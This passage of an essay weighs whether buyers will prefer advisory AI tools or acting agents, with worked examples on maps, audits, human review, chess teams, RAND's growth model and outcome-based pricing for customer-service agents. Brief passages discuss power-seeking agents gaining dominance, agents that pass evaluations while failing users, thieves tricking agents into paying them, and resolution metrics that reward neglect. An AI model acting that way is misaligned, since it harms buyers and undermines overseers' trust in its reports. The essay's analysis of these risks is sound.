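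Google is still investing in the map as a source of information. In March 2026, *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) announced the company's biggest upgrade to navigation in more than a decade, along with Ask Maps, which answers questions about places in conversation. Alphabet owns both businesses and evidently expects both to have customers.

Many driverless rides probably replace rides with a human driver. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo's arrival, though other changes in the city could explain part of the decline. A passenger who switches from Uber to Waymo was already paying someone else to drive, so it is the Uber driver who no longer needs directions.

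A map also helps people choose where to go, as well as how to get there. Ask Maps, for example, suggests cafés with short queues or plans a road trip with several stops. A taxi passenger still has to choose a destination, and people who can travel without driving may well look up more places to go. If so, more taxis would mean more use of the map.

Price also separates the two. Google Maps is free for drivers, whereas taxi passengers pay for every trip, and even then the fares may not cover the cost of the trips. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Some of that loss belongs to the division's other businesses, but Waymo has also been raising money from investors and lenders to pay for its expansion. Hubbard gives some of the reasons why rides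 are expensive to provide: in California, 47.9 percent of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in the third quarter carried no passenger, and staff had to help a car remotely about four times in every hundred rides. No seller yet offers a ride for the price of directions, so we can infer little from the map's popularity about what travellers would choose if the two cost the same.

Directions can also change the outcome for people who never asked for them. Gwern points out that many drivers follow the recommendations of Google Maps and Waze, and that advice which suits each driver can make traffic worse for all of them, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 cars travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes n/100 minutes when n cars use it, and a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. One route begins with its narrow road and the other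 ends with it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes almost no time opens between the two narrow roads. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, so an app that finds each driver the fastest route will send everyone along both narrow roads. The trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching to a wide road, because that trip would take 85.

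Every driver in this example received accurate advice and arrived 15 minutes later than before. Someone who controlled all 4,000 cars could keep them off the shortcut, which is an advantage of acting over advising. But that advantage comes from controlling most of the traffic. A taxi company with a few hundred cars on these roads would do best to send them down the shortcut like everyone else.

### Audits and credit ratings

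A company pays an auditor to check its accounts, usually because it wants something from people who will read the report, such as a cheaper loan. Suppose that 80 percent of companies applying for loans have sound accounts, and that an honest auditor approves 95 percent of those and mistakenly approves 10 percent of the others. Out of 100 companies, the auditor approves 76 sound ones and 2 unsound ones, so a lender who sees an approval can be about 97 percent confident that the accounts are sound. Now suppose that the auditor earns a fee only if the loan goes through, and therefore approves every company. A lender who sees an approval can then be only 80 percent confident, the same as without an audit, and the company no longer gets the cheaper loan it wanted.

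People still buy audits for the sake of an outcome. But an auditor contributes to that outcome only if they aren't aiming at it, which is why American rules forbid auditors to charge audit clients fees that depend on the audit's findings.

Credit ratings show how hard it is to sell information without being pushed toward the outcome the customer wants. The large rating agencies earn most of their fees from the companies and banks whose bonds they rate, and an issuer who dislikes a rating can take the next bond to a competitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and many critics blamed the fees. If the critics were right, issuers pushed the agencies toward the outcome they wanted, as the commercial argument predicts, and this made the ratings worse.

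An AI auditor would need the same distance, but it could still request invoices, write to banks to confirm balances and decide which warehouses to inspect without anyone approving each step. Its objective could still cover only how well its report fits the evidence, and lenders would have good reason to insist on that. Because such an auditor could be an agent, audits aren't evidence that buyers will prefer Tool AI. They matter for the fourth link because customers have a reason to pay for an output-directed objective.

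Products that people buy for information alone expose a gap in what Gwern calls a trivial proof that agents can match or beat tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better whenever action helps. Given enough data to learn when to hold back, it should do at least as well as any tool. This works if the buyer cares only about how good the information is. But a lender who relies on an audit also cares about what the auditor stands to gain. An auditor who could profit from the loan is worth less to the lender than one who couldn't, even if both would have written the same report.

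### What Gwern and Soares reply

Gwern says of the map example that the map was always a substitute for being driven. This is probably right for commuters, many of whom would accept the imagined offer of arrival at the same price. But if the map is a substitute, people will buy information for as long as what they would prefer is missing, too expensive or not good enough, and that can be a long time. Hong counts 15 American cities with Waymo's service, and travellers everywhere else have much the same choice as in 2012.

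The answer also works only where people want the product as a means to something else. A hiker has to do the walking himself, and a reader wants the novel itself. Patients and boards do want an outcome beyond the advice, so Gwern is partly right about them, but he would still have to show that they would give up the decision to get that outcome.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, takes a different view. In 2022 Ronny Fernandez asked him on Twitter what he thought of Grace's essay, which describes a possible economy in which most demand is for systems without goals. Soares answered that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter". By non-optimizers he presumably meant systems that don't search for the best way to bring about some result. He gave no argument for this, and said he might have offered more than a tweet if he had been less harried.

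The first half of that sentence is a large concession, because if narrow systems without goals can exist, developers can build and sell them, and the case for danger cannot depend on their disappearing. The second half is no longer about what buyers prefer. Translation programs and maps could make up most of the market without restraining one very capable agent. In 2012 a reader similarly told Karnofsky that agents with a small share of the market could account for most of the danger.

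For this to be true, agents would have to be far better than everything else at the things that bring power, and all other systems combined would have to be of little help against them. Carlsmith accepts part of the first condition, since he expects strategic planners to be very useful, but he is less sure of the second. He expects any dangerous planners to arrive in a world full of other AI systems, which may have large effects of their own and may help people manage the risk. He adds that those systems could also make matters worse, since an economy that already runs on machines would give a power-seeking system more to work with than one that still depends on people.

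## When a system that acts is worth more than advice

A company that could buy either a Tool AI or an Agent AI for the same job has to weigh the labour it would save against the mistakes it would no longer catch. The agent is the better purchase when

S + Δp × V > ΔC + ΔL

S is the value of the human labour the agent saves. V is what the outcome is worth to the buyer, and Δp is the probability that the agent achieves it minus the probability that a person using the tool does. ΔC is the agent's extra price. ΔL is the extra expected loss from wrong actions, such as a refund sent to the wrong customer or damages a court orders the buyer to pay, excluding the loss from missing the outcome itself.

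The table applies the formula to a routine customer-support question and to a legal dispute worth $100,000, with invented figures.

| | Routine question | $100,000 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved (S) | $5 | $500 |
| Change in expected outcome (Δp × V) | $0 | −$1,000 (one point less likely to succeed) |
| Extra price (ΔC) | $1 | $0 |
| Extra loss from wrong actions (ΔL) | $0.50 | $0 |
| Agent's net advantage | $3.50 | −$500 |

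In the dispute case, the agent is worth less than advice, even though it costs nothing extra and never does any damage. A fall of half a percentage point in the chance of success would be enough to cancel the saving. In the support case, if answering a question is worth $20 to the company, the agent could fail 17 more customers in every hundred and still be worth buying.

Most buyers could not detect a fall of half a percentage point. Even for a fall of a full point, from 70 to 69 percent, a company would have to try each system on about 33,000 disputes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with an ordinary statistical test. A support department can collect that many cases, but a company with three disputes a year has to guess the size of the fall, which determines whether the system is worth more than advice.

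Fradkin, Horton and their co-authors, in a chapter on the economics of AI agents, also treat the demand for agents as derived demand, with users weighing the quality of a decision against the effort saved. But the person who saves the effort may not bear the loss if the decision is bad. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models an employee who decides how much work to hand to an AI and how carefully to check it. In the model, the employer's benefit from success and loss from failure are separate from the employee's effort. An employee who would get a free afternoon by delegating the dispute, and would suffer little if it went badly, might delegate it even though the company would be $500 worse off overall.

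*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) gives a similar rule for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant. Let R be the probability of success, F the cost of a failure, and K the agent's extra cost in time and inconvenience, which is negative if the agent saves both. The agent is at least as cheap when

R_agent ≥ R_chat + K/F

The paper concludes that a few very expensive failures favour adopting agents earlier. This is right if the agent is more reliable but slower or more awkward to use, because a large F then makes the extra reliability worth the inconvenience. It is wrong if the agent saves labour but makes more mistakes, which is the kind Gwern expects to win. If such an agent saves $500 and its success rate is one percentage point lower, the rule favours using it only when a failure costs less than $50,000.

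### How much to review

A buyer can also let an agent take some actions alone and have a person approve the rest, as New York does with its tax-collection software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of this choice. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from an unreviewed action when few others go unreviewed. Mistakes can build on earlier mistakes that nobody caught, so the harm per action grows as a grows, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is then

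(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

and the cheapest share of unreviewed actions is (c − h)/(2βh), provided that this lies between 0 and 1.

In the paper's examples, when the harm is about a third of the cost of a review, the agent should take 78 percent of its actions alone. The share falls to 8 percent when the harm is 80 percent of the cost of a review, and a person should approve everything when the harm exceeds that cost. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate from data, so the exact shares matter less than how steeply they fall. If the model is roughly right, two companies with moderately different stakes could want very different amounts of autonomy from the same system. A seller would then do better to let buyers adjust the level of autonomy than to choose one level for everybody.

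The formula also assumes that review works perfectly, since it gives a reviewed action a cost of c and no chance of harm. Real reviewers get tired, and some know less about the job than the system does.

### When the person becomes the slow step

Review takes time as well as money, and its share of the total time grows as the rest of the job gets faster. Engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer, and the law also applies to a person in a chain of steps. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time, removing it makes the whole process 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

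Suppose a job takes ten hours, and one of them is a person's work. Removing the person cuts the job to nine hours, making it 1.11 times as fast. If AI first cuts the other nine hours to 0.1, the job takes 1.1 hours with the person and 0.1 without, so removing the person makes it 11 times as fast.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make the trading more than twice as fast. Gwern concludes that the gain from replacing the overseer becomes much larger as AI improves.

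But the labour saved is one hour in both versions of the ten-hour job, so at $50 an hour, S is $50 both before and after the AI improves. Any further gain depends on how much the buyer values speed. A trader loses the whole trade if the price has moved by the time the overseer agrees, so removing the overseer raises the trader's chance of success. A landlord who wants a lease checked may not care whether the check takes 66 minutes or six.

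A buyer with many jobs can get around the delay by hiring more reviewers. If the AI can do its part of ten jobs in an hour and a reviewer can approve only one, ten reviewers will keep up. But the buyer still pays for an hour of labour per job, which may matter a great deal once the AI's work is cheap. If the AI's part of a job costs $1 and the review costs $50, a rival that drops the review can charge about a fiftieth of the price. Customers who can't judge the quality of the work may well go to the rival. So Amdahl's law gives the commercial argument real support where delay ruins the outcome or sellers compete mainly on price, and much less elsewhere.

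The law also treats the length of the human step as fixed, though a better tool can shorten it. If clearer summaries cut the review to 0.1 hours, the whole job takes 0.2 hours, and removing the person only doubles the speed.

### Human and computer chess teams

Chess players have combined human and machine judgment for almost thirty years, long enough to show what happens to the human contribution as the machine improves. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes an early match in León, Spain, in 1998, when Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each had a computer beside him. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with the computers they tied 3–3, because the machines cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

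In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov attributes their win to their skill in directing their computers to look deeply into particular positions.

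The evidence on move quality is more mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Ken Regan, uses a 2013 chess program to compare 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 with about as many by computers alone. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched the program's first choice, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the size of their mistakes. *Modeling the Centaur*, a study of simulated chess teams, nevertheless counts the tournaments as a success for the human-machine teams. It notes that players reported learning where they were better than their program and where it was better, even though the program was stronger overall.

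This advantage did not last. According to Gwern, human mistakes were deciding more of the games from around 2007. But those players were under time pressure. Correspondence players have days to think about a move and may use any program they like, so their results are a better test of whether a careful person can still improve on the program's play.

For a while, a careful person could still add something to a computer's analysis in correspondence chess. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls beating the reigning Russian champion in a 2017 event with a new move that he had thought of himself and checked by computer before play started. Then programs based on neural networks arrived. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error.

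Draws were common before that. In the 28th final, players drew 87 percent of the games, according to The Washington Times (2016). *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) shows that 126 of the 136 games in the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, were draws. The other ten were wins only because one of the players had died, and the ten opponents who received those wins share the title.

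All these draws suggest that the human part no longer affects the result, perhaps because the programs now make so few mistakes that nothing could. They don't show that people make the computers play worse. In the buyer's formula, Δp is then about zero, and a person's months of work are spent for no benefit. Somebody who only wanted the result would let the computer play alone, but correspondence players evidently enjoy the work. Tani counts 1,086 entrants in 2024 to the tournaments where players earn titles, 6 percent more than the year before. The federation has had trouble, though, finding enough qualified players for its world finals.

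A helpful reviewer can become harmful if they spoil more good work than they fix bad work. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker who detects an error in the AI's output redoes the task without the AI. Suppose the worker catches 60 percent of the AI's errors and gets 90 percent of the repeated tasks right. If the AI alone succeeds 95 percent of the time, checking adds 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 2.7 percentage points. The worker may also reject good work. If they reject 10 percent of the AI's correct results and get one in ten of those repeats wrong, checking loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 point, so the worker is still useful.

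If the AI improves until it succeeds 99 percent of the time, the same worker adds about 0.5 percentage points to the success rate by fixing failures and subtracts about 1 by spoiling good results. The company would then get better results without the check, even if the worker's time were free.

Both the chess record and this calculation depend on everyone agreeing about what counts as success. People add least when the goal is fixed in advance and the machine is already better at reaching it. But a patient who overrules a treatment plan because she has to look after her mother until June isn't making a mistake that a better program would avoid.

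### Why an agent may do worse than a tool

Gwern gives a "trivial proof" that an agent can match or beat any tool. One exception is that lenders distrust an auditor with a stake in the loan. The proof can also fail for a buyer who cares only about results.

Giving a system the power to act cannot make its best option worse, but the buyer gets the option the system picks, which may not be the best one. Suppose that acting is worth $5 more than informing in 95 of every 100 cases and $200 less in the other five. An agent that recognises all five and only informs in them leaves the buyer $475 better off than a tool would. An agent that recognises only two gains the same $475 but loses $600 on the other three, leaving the buyer $125 worse off than a tool would, even though it could have held back in those three as well.

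Gwern partly anticipates this, since the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future for the benefits of experimenting to make up for the losses. These conditions are easy to meet for refunds, where a seller can learn from thousands of small cases and spread the cost of the bad ones over many customers. A company with a single $100,000 dispute has no later disputes in which to make up for a loss. Sellers can train the agent partly on simulated cases, but then the buyer has to trust that the simulation included the five bad cases in a hundred.

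Even an agent that always chose correctly could cost more than it gained. It needs access to the company's money to pay refunds. Somebody has to set up that access, keep records of its use and guard it against thieves, who may try to trick the agent into paying them. These costs arise whether or not the agent acts on a given day. If they come to $2 per case and acting gains $1.50 per case, the tool is the better purchase.

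People also give agents vague instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failed delegation, points out that users therefore leave the agent to decide much of how to do a task. This gives the agent new ways to depart from what they expected. An agent may pass its evaluations and still fail the user, often in ways that are hard for the user to notice. A user who reads a bad plan may at least notice the problem before the plan is carried out.

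The system's values may also differ from the buyer's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when it is rational to delegate to such a system. It finds that delegating a single kind of decision can be rational even if alignment is imperfect. Many people let a financial adviser invest their money because the adviser's skill is worth more to them than the fees. Similarly, a capable system that can handle a wider range of problems may be worth more than a perfectly aligned one that can handle fewer. But a buyer who is willing to delegate every possible decision needs a system whose values almost perfectly match their own.

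This is a serious limit on the proof, because Gwern's agent must decide for itself, in every situation, whether to act or only inform. A buyer has to trust it with all of those decisions to accept that an agent always does at least as well as a tool. The commercial argument can work with more limited trust, since someone buying an agent for refunds under $50 only has to trust it with those refunds. Most of the argument's examples need only this limited trust.

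### RAND's estimate for a whole economy

The buyer's formula applies to one purchase at a time. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimates what the choice between tools and agents could be worth to an entire advanced economy. It compares two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World it can replace any worker or researcher, and agents can multiply.

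In both worlds, output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and labour. With L as the number of human workers, output in Tool World is

Y = K^α (A L)^(1−α)

In Agent World, N agents join the workforce, and each does the work of ω people:

Y = K^α [A (L + ωN)]^(1−α)

Capital's share of output, α, is 0.35. The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, N = χK_C, where χ is the number of agents a unit of hardware can run. Society invests a share of its output in hardware every year, and the price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of its 2025 level.

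Research raises the level of technology, A, according to the equation dA/dt = λR^βA^φ, where R is research effort, λ measures how productive research is, β is 1 and φ starts at 0.45. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A therefore falls as A rises, which represents new ideas becoming harder to find. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by 1 + ψ, where ψ is the boost each gets from AI tools. In Agent World, AI researchers add to R directly, and each counts as at least one human researcher.

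Sytsma takes the ordinary economic figures, such as the saving rate and the growth of the workforce, from historical data and official projections. For AI there is little or no history to draw on, so the model tries wide ranges:

- An agent does the work of 1 to 10 people.
- Tools raise a researcher's output by 10 to 90 percent.
- Society spends 0.3 to 10 percent of its output on computing hardware.
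- A unit of hardware supports between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents.
- From a starting year between 2026 and 2030, agents can help to create more agents, which makes χ rise as hardware gets cheaper.

The model then runs 1,000 times with different combinations of values. Average growth is 1.8 percent a year without AI, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The mean gap between the two AI worlds is 3.8 percentage points and the median is 2.6. Growth is higher in Tool World in about 2 percent of runs, by roughly 0.1 points, when agents are inefficient and short of hardware. The average results fall within the range of expert forecasts found in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026), which put AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade at anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent.

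RAND's publication gives inconsistent figures for the size of Agent World's economy in 2045 relative to Tool World's: "nearly four times", 3.6 times, 3.55 times and "roughly three times". It also gives two values for how fast computing hardware wears out (10 and 15 percent a year) and two upper limits for an agent's productivity in research (10 and 20 times a human's).

None of the four ratios describes a typical run. After twenty years, an economy growing at 5.8 percent would be 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2.0 percent. At the median rate of 4.6 percent, it would be only about 1.7 times as large. The average ratio is higher because growth explodes in a few runs. If Agent World ended up 1,000 times richer in just one of 1,000 runs, that run would add 1 to the average.

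Much of the gap follows from how the model defines the two worlds. In Tool World, the labour force is human and grows by about 13 percent in twenty years. In Agent World, a dollar buys about 26 times as much hardware in 2045 as in 2025, and each unit of hardware can run more agents. Sytsma acknowledges this, calling Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising" because the model ties Tool World to human population growth.

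Tool World is also poorer than it needs to be, because tools in the model help researchers have ideas but do nothing directly for a nurse, a programmer or a lawyer. If tools made every worker 30 percent more productive by 2045, that alone would add about one percentage point a year to growth, several times the 0.2 points they add in the model. Agents in the model, meanwhile, are perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma notes that studies of current AI suggest instead that people and AI complement each other, in which case the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too.

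The growth gap is also a poor guide to what any one buyer would gain. Agent World grows much faster only in runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, and growth barely changes in runs where their share stays below a quarter. A company that replaces three analysts with agents saves what those analysts cost, but most of the benefit from faster research across the economy goes to others. Agents can also harm others, and a buyer who doesn't have to pay for that harm will leave it out of ΔL. Private demand for agents could therefore be weaker or stronger than the social case for them.

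Sytsma leaves ΔL out of the model by assuming that developers have made the agents safe and that the agents work for human ends. To make up for its slower growth, Tool World's unmodelled advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's annual output in 2025, with the lower figure for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma considers the threshold through 2045 relatively modest, given the losses a catastrophe could cause. For a society that counted a catastrophe as the loss of a hundred years' output, a rough expected-value calculation would favour tools if agents raised the chance of one by more than about one to three percentage points.

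## How sellers charge for outcomes, and what they count

If companies want outcomes from AI, they would naturally pay for outcomes too. Most sellers of business software have instead charged by the seat, meaning a fee for each employee who uses the software. This is awkward when the software does the employees' work, because the better it works, the fewer seats the customer needs. *The Digital Payroll* (2026), a study of AI pricing by the investment firm Activant, repeats an example from the head of pricing at Intercom, a customer-service software company. If an AI agent shrinks a support team from 1,000 people to 200, a seller that charges by the seat loses most of its revenue from that customer.

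Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays only when the seller records an agreed result. These contracts are most developed in customer service, where companies have thousands of similar conversations and know roughly what each one costs them in wages. Even there, sellers count a measurable proxy for the outcome the buyer cares about.

### Fin's four billable events

Intercom's AI agent, Fin, answers customers by chat, email and telephone. The company later renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce completed its purchase of it for $3.6 billion in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). For chat and email, *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) lists four events that lead to a charge, with at most one charge per conversation.

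| Event | Price | What the buyer probably wants | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution: the customer asks for no further help after Fin's last answer | $0.99 | A solved problem | The customer gives up |
| Procedure handoff: Fin completes steps that the buyer designed to end with a transfer | $0.99 | A case that an employee can finish quickly | The employee has to ask everything again |
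| Disqualification: Fin decides that a prospect doesn't meet the buyer's criteria | $0.99 | No staff time spent on hopeless prospects | Fin turns away someone who would have bought |
| Qualification: Fin decides that a prospect meets the criteria and sends them to the next step | $9.99 | A sale | The prospect never buys |

A customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "that helped." But if the customer leaves after an answer without confirming, Intercom assumes a resolution and charges the same $0.99. Sher says this includes customers who leave because the answer frustrated them. The buyer also pays when a customer asks for a person but stops replying while Fin is collecting information that the buyer has set it to gather before the transfer. On phone calls, Intercom counts an outcome once the caller has received at least one answer and the call has ended.

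The terms do protect the buyer in other ways. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It charges nothing if Fin's last message was a question the customer didn't answer, or if Fin detects that the customer is frustrated and hands the conversation to a person. Buyers can also look up every conversation they paid for.

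Intercom reports that Fin resolves an average of 76 percent of queries without a human. Since silence counts as a resolution, this probably includes some people who gave up. Suppose a company has 100 conversations and Fin resolves 76, but ten of those customers actually left in annoyance. Intercom counts all ten as successes and charges the company $9.90 for them. If losing each customer costs $20 in future profit, the company also loses $200. The overcharge is small, and the greater danger is that the buyer or the seller will try to raise the resolution rate, which also rises when people give up. Intercom builds the part of Fin that detects frustration, and it earns $0.99 for some of the conversations in which frustration goes unnoticed. That payment alone rewards Intercom for neglecting the detector, though Intercom may still maintain it well because unhappy buyers can leave.

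Many resolutions consist only of information. In one of Sher's examples, a shopper asks for running shoes under $100, Fin recommends some, and the shopper browses them without complaint. The shop pays $0.99 whether or not the shopper buys a pair. Fin acted for the shop, since no employee approved the recommendation, but it only gave advice. A seller can therefore charge for an outcome even when its system changes nothing beyond the conversation.

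Until March 12, 2026, Intercom charged only for resolutions. It now also charges for handoffs that are part of Procedures, the instructions a buyer writes for complicated cases. In a payment dispute, for example, Fin might collect the details and then pass the case to the billing team. If Fin transfers the same customer because it can't help, Intercom doesn't charge. Charging for a prepared case seems fair when the buyer asked for one, but the case is a deliverable, a finished piece of work for a person to use. The customer's problem is still unsolved when Intercom records the outcome.

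The sales charge is the furthest from what the buyer wants. Fin's maker charges $9.99 for a qualified prospect, even if Fin only sends them to a page where they can sign up themselves. If one in twenty such prospects buys something, the company using Fin pays about $200 per sale, or about $400 if one in forty does. That company writes the criteria, but Fin decides who meets them, and its maker earns ten times as much for a prospect who qualifies as for one who doesn't. HubSpot, another software company, charges $1 for each prospect its agent recommends contacting, according to The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, and that charge doesn't depend on a sale either.

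### Sierra, Zendesk and Salesforce

Sierra, co-founded by former Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor, comes closer to charging for money earned or saved. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives a resolved conversation, an upsell and a "saved cancellation" as examples, the last meaning that a customer who was about to leave decides to stay. Sierra and each buyer agree on the criteria in advance. A saved cancellation is easy to count, but the customer may leave the next month, or may have stayed only because the agent made leaving tedious.

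In a 2025 interview that Morgan quotes in *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*, Taylor said that under most customers' contracts, a transfer to a real person is free. Sierra is slightly more cautious on its own page, where it promises no charge "in most cases." Sierra suggests charging by the conversation when the agent only greets people or directs them to the right department.

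Zendesk has changed its terms more often. It began charging for automated resolutions in August 2024, at $1.50 each for buyers who commit in advance and $2 for others. It used to count some automatic email replies as resolutions if neither the customer nor an employee wrote again within 72 hours, but it stopped charging for those replies in May 2026. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) divides resolutions into two classes. In a "contained" resolution, the AI handled the request without a person stepping in. In a "verified" resolution, further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions.

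This test is stricter than Fin's, but Zendesk now includes both classes in the automation rate that buyers see on their dashboards. If 40 of a company's 100 conversations end in verified resolutions and 15 in contained ones, its reported rate rises from 40 to 55 percent with no change in the service.

The verification also has limits. An AI evaluator reads the conversation after the customer has been silent for up to 72 hours. The Pricing Conundrum gives the hypothetical example of a furniture shop customer who gives up and buys from a competitor. That conversation could look just like one with a satisfied customer, and only a later call or purchase record would show the difference. Zendesk itself complains that the market's definition of resolution "varies wildly."

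In November 2026 Zendesk introduced Unlimited, a plan with no charge for seats. According to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026), prices start at $0.99 for a resolved conversation and $0.15 for a completed back-office task. Unlike Zendesk's older plans, Unlimited charges for each conversation resolved, "whether by AI, a human, or both." Zendesk still evaluates the outcomes itself. The plan is in early access, and the older plans remain on sale.

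Salesforce has tried almost every pricing method. It launched its Agentforce agents in late 2024 at $2 per conversation, whatever the result. In May 2025, Salesforce (2025) added a price of $0.10 per action, and it later began selling monthly per-user licences. In July 2026 it introduced a ready-made Help Agent that costs $2 per resolution. On Salesforce's own help site, its agents resolve 70 percent of inquiries. At that rate, $2 per resolution comes to $1.40 per conversation, 30 percent less than the original price.

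Salesforce's launch announcement promises no charge if the customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy," but the detailed rules are narrower. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* gives the formal definition of a chargeable conversation, which Martin got from a Salesforce executive. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. It must also either end without a transfer to a person or receive explicitly positive final feedback. A customer who walks away unhappy without saying so can therefore cost the buyer $2. When Martin asked about a customer who closes the browser tab and goes to a competitor, the executive answered that Salesforce can't see why a customer closed the tab or what they did next.

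| Seller | Price of a resolution | If the customer falls silent | If a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Charge, if Fin's last message was an answer | No charge, unless the buyer planned the handoff |
| Sierra | Varies by contract | Depends on the agreed criteria | Usually no charge |
| Zendesk, older plans | $1.50 or $2 | Charge, if the AI evaluator approves | No charge |
| Zendesk Unlimited | From $0.99 | Depends on Zendesk's evaluation | Charge, if the issue gets resolved |
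| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | Charge, after at least two turns | No charge, unless the final feedback is positive |

### What buyers tell surveys

Few buyers seem to prefer these contracts. Activant reports that when the investment bank Piper Sandler asked in the first quarter of 2026 what pricing enterprises prefer, only 7 percent of answers favoured outcome-based pricing. Hybrid pricing, which usually combines a subscription with usage charges, got 37 percent, add-on subscriptions 29, pure usage charges 16, and more expensive tiers 12.

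Activant doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of respondents. It calls the study a "partner survey," and partners in this industry are usually firms that resell software or install it for others. If that is the case here, the 7 percent is an estimate by those firms rather than a count of the enterprises themselves, and the firms may earn more from some kinds of contract than from others.

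In other surveys, buyers stated their preferences directly, and their answers varied. L.E.K. Consulting's *How Consumption-Based Pricing Reshapes Growth, Profitability and Value* cites the investor Andreessen Horowitz's survey of 100 chief information officers. Of these, 39 percent preferred to pay for use, 23 percent wanted a hybrid, which could include an outcome component, and 21 percent preferred seats. In a survey of 830 technology decision-makers, Futurum (2026) found that 42.9 percent wanted to pay for generative AI features by use. Yet in August, Futurum's *The Pricing Split* (2026) advised sellers to charge by the seat, or to cap the bill, for AI they sell separately, because buyers were asking for that. The answers vary so much that they probably depend on how the question describes the alternatives.

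Figures for what sellers offer vary even more, mainly because researchers count different things. AlixPartners' *Outcome-based software pricing* found that 4 of 65 software companies had fully adopted outcome-based pricing. The consulting firm Bain found that about 10 percent of the companies it studied rely on outcomes to price their AI. In Nalpeiron's *How do B2B software companies price their AI features?* (2026), 44 percent of 255 companies reported using some outcome- or value-based pricing, but respondents could choose several answers. A company such as Salesforce, which charges for results in one product and for seats in others, would count in Nalpeiron's total but not in AlixPartners'.

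Outcome-based pricing seems to be spreading. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey of AI builders by the investment firm ICONIQ in which use of this pricing rose from 18 to 23 percent in six months. The Information reports in *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* that OpenAI now offers it to some major customers.

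### Why results are hard to sell

All these surveys measure what buyers want to be billed for. A buyer can badly want an outcome and still have good reasons not to contract for it.

One problem with charging for outcomes is that the outcome may appear long after the work. A shop wants customers who come back next year, but the AI seller wants to be paid this month. Activant describes the same problem with disputed card payments. A company that charges for each dispute it wins may wait weeks to learn the result, and by then it has closed its accounts for the period in which it did the work.

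Most outcomes also have several causes. Fin can't answer well if a company's help pages are out of date, and a qualified prospect may walk away because the salesperson was rude. HighRadius, which makes software for finance departments, charges a fraction of the money its clients save. Somebody has to estimate what the client would have spent without the software, and the seller benefits if that estimate is high, while the client benefits if it is low. Parloa, which also sells customer-service agents, argues that sellers add a permanent premium to cover this uncertainty, and that buyers keep paying it after performance has stabilized.

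A seller can reduce both problems by charging for something that happens sooner and depends more on its own work. Intercom, for example, charges for a qualified prospect instead of a sale. But these earlier events are further from what the buyer wants, which is why the proxies in these contracts are so crude.

Even with a perfect measure, someone has to bear the risk of bad luck. A standard model in contract economics shows how much of that risk the seller should take. The seller's effort adds value e and costs the seller ce²/2. The measured result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck, with mean zero and variance σ². The buyer pays a fixed sum plus a share b of x. If r measures how much the seller dislikes risk, this risk costs the seller rb²σ²/2.

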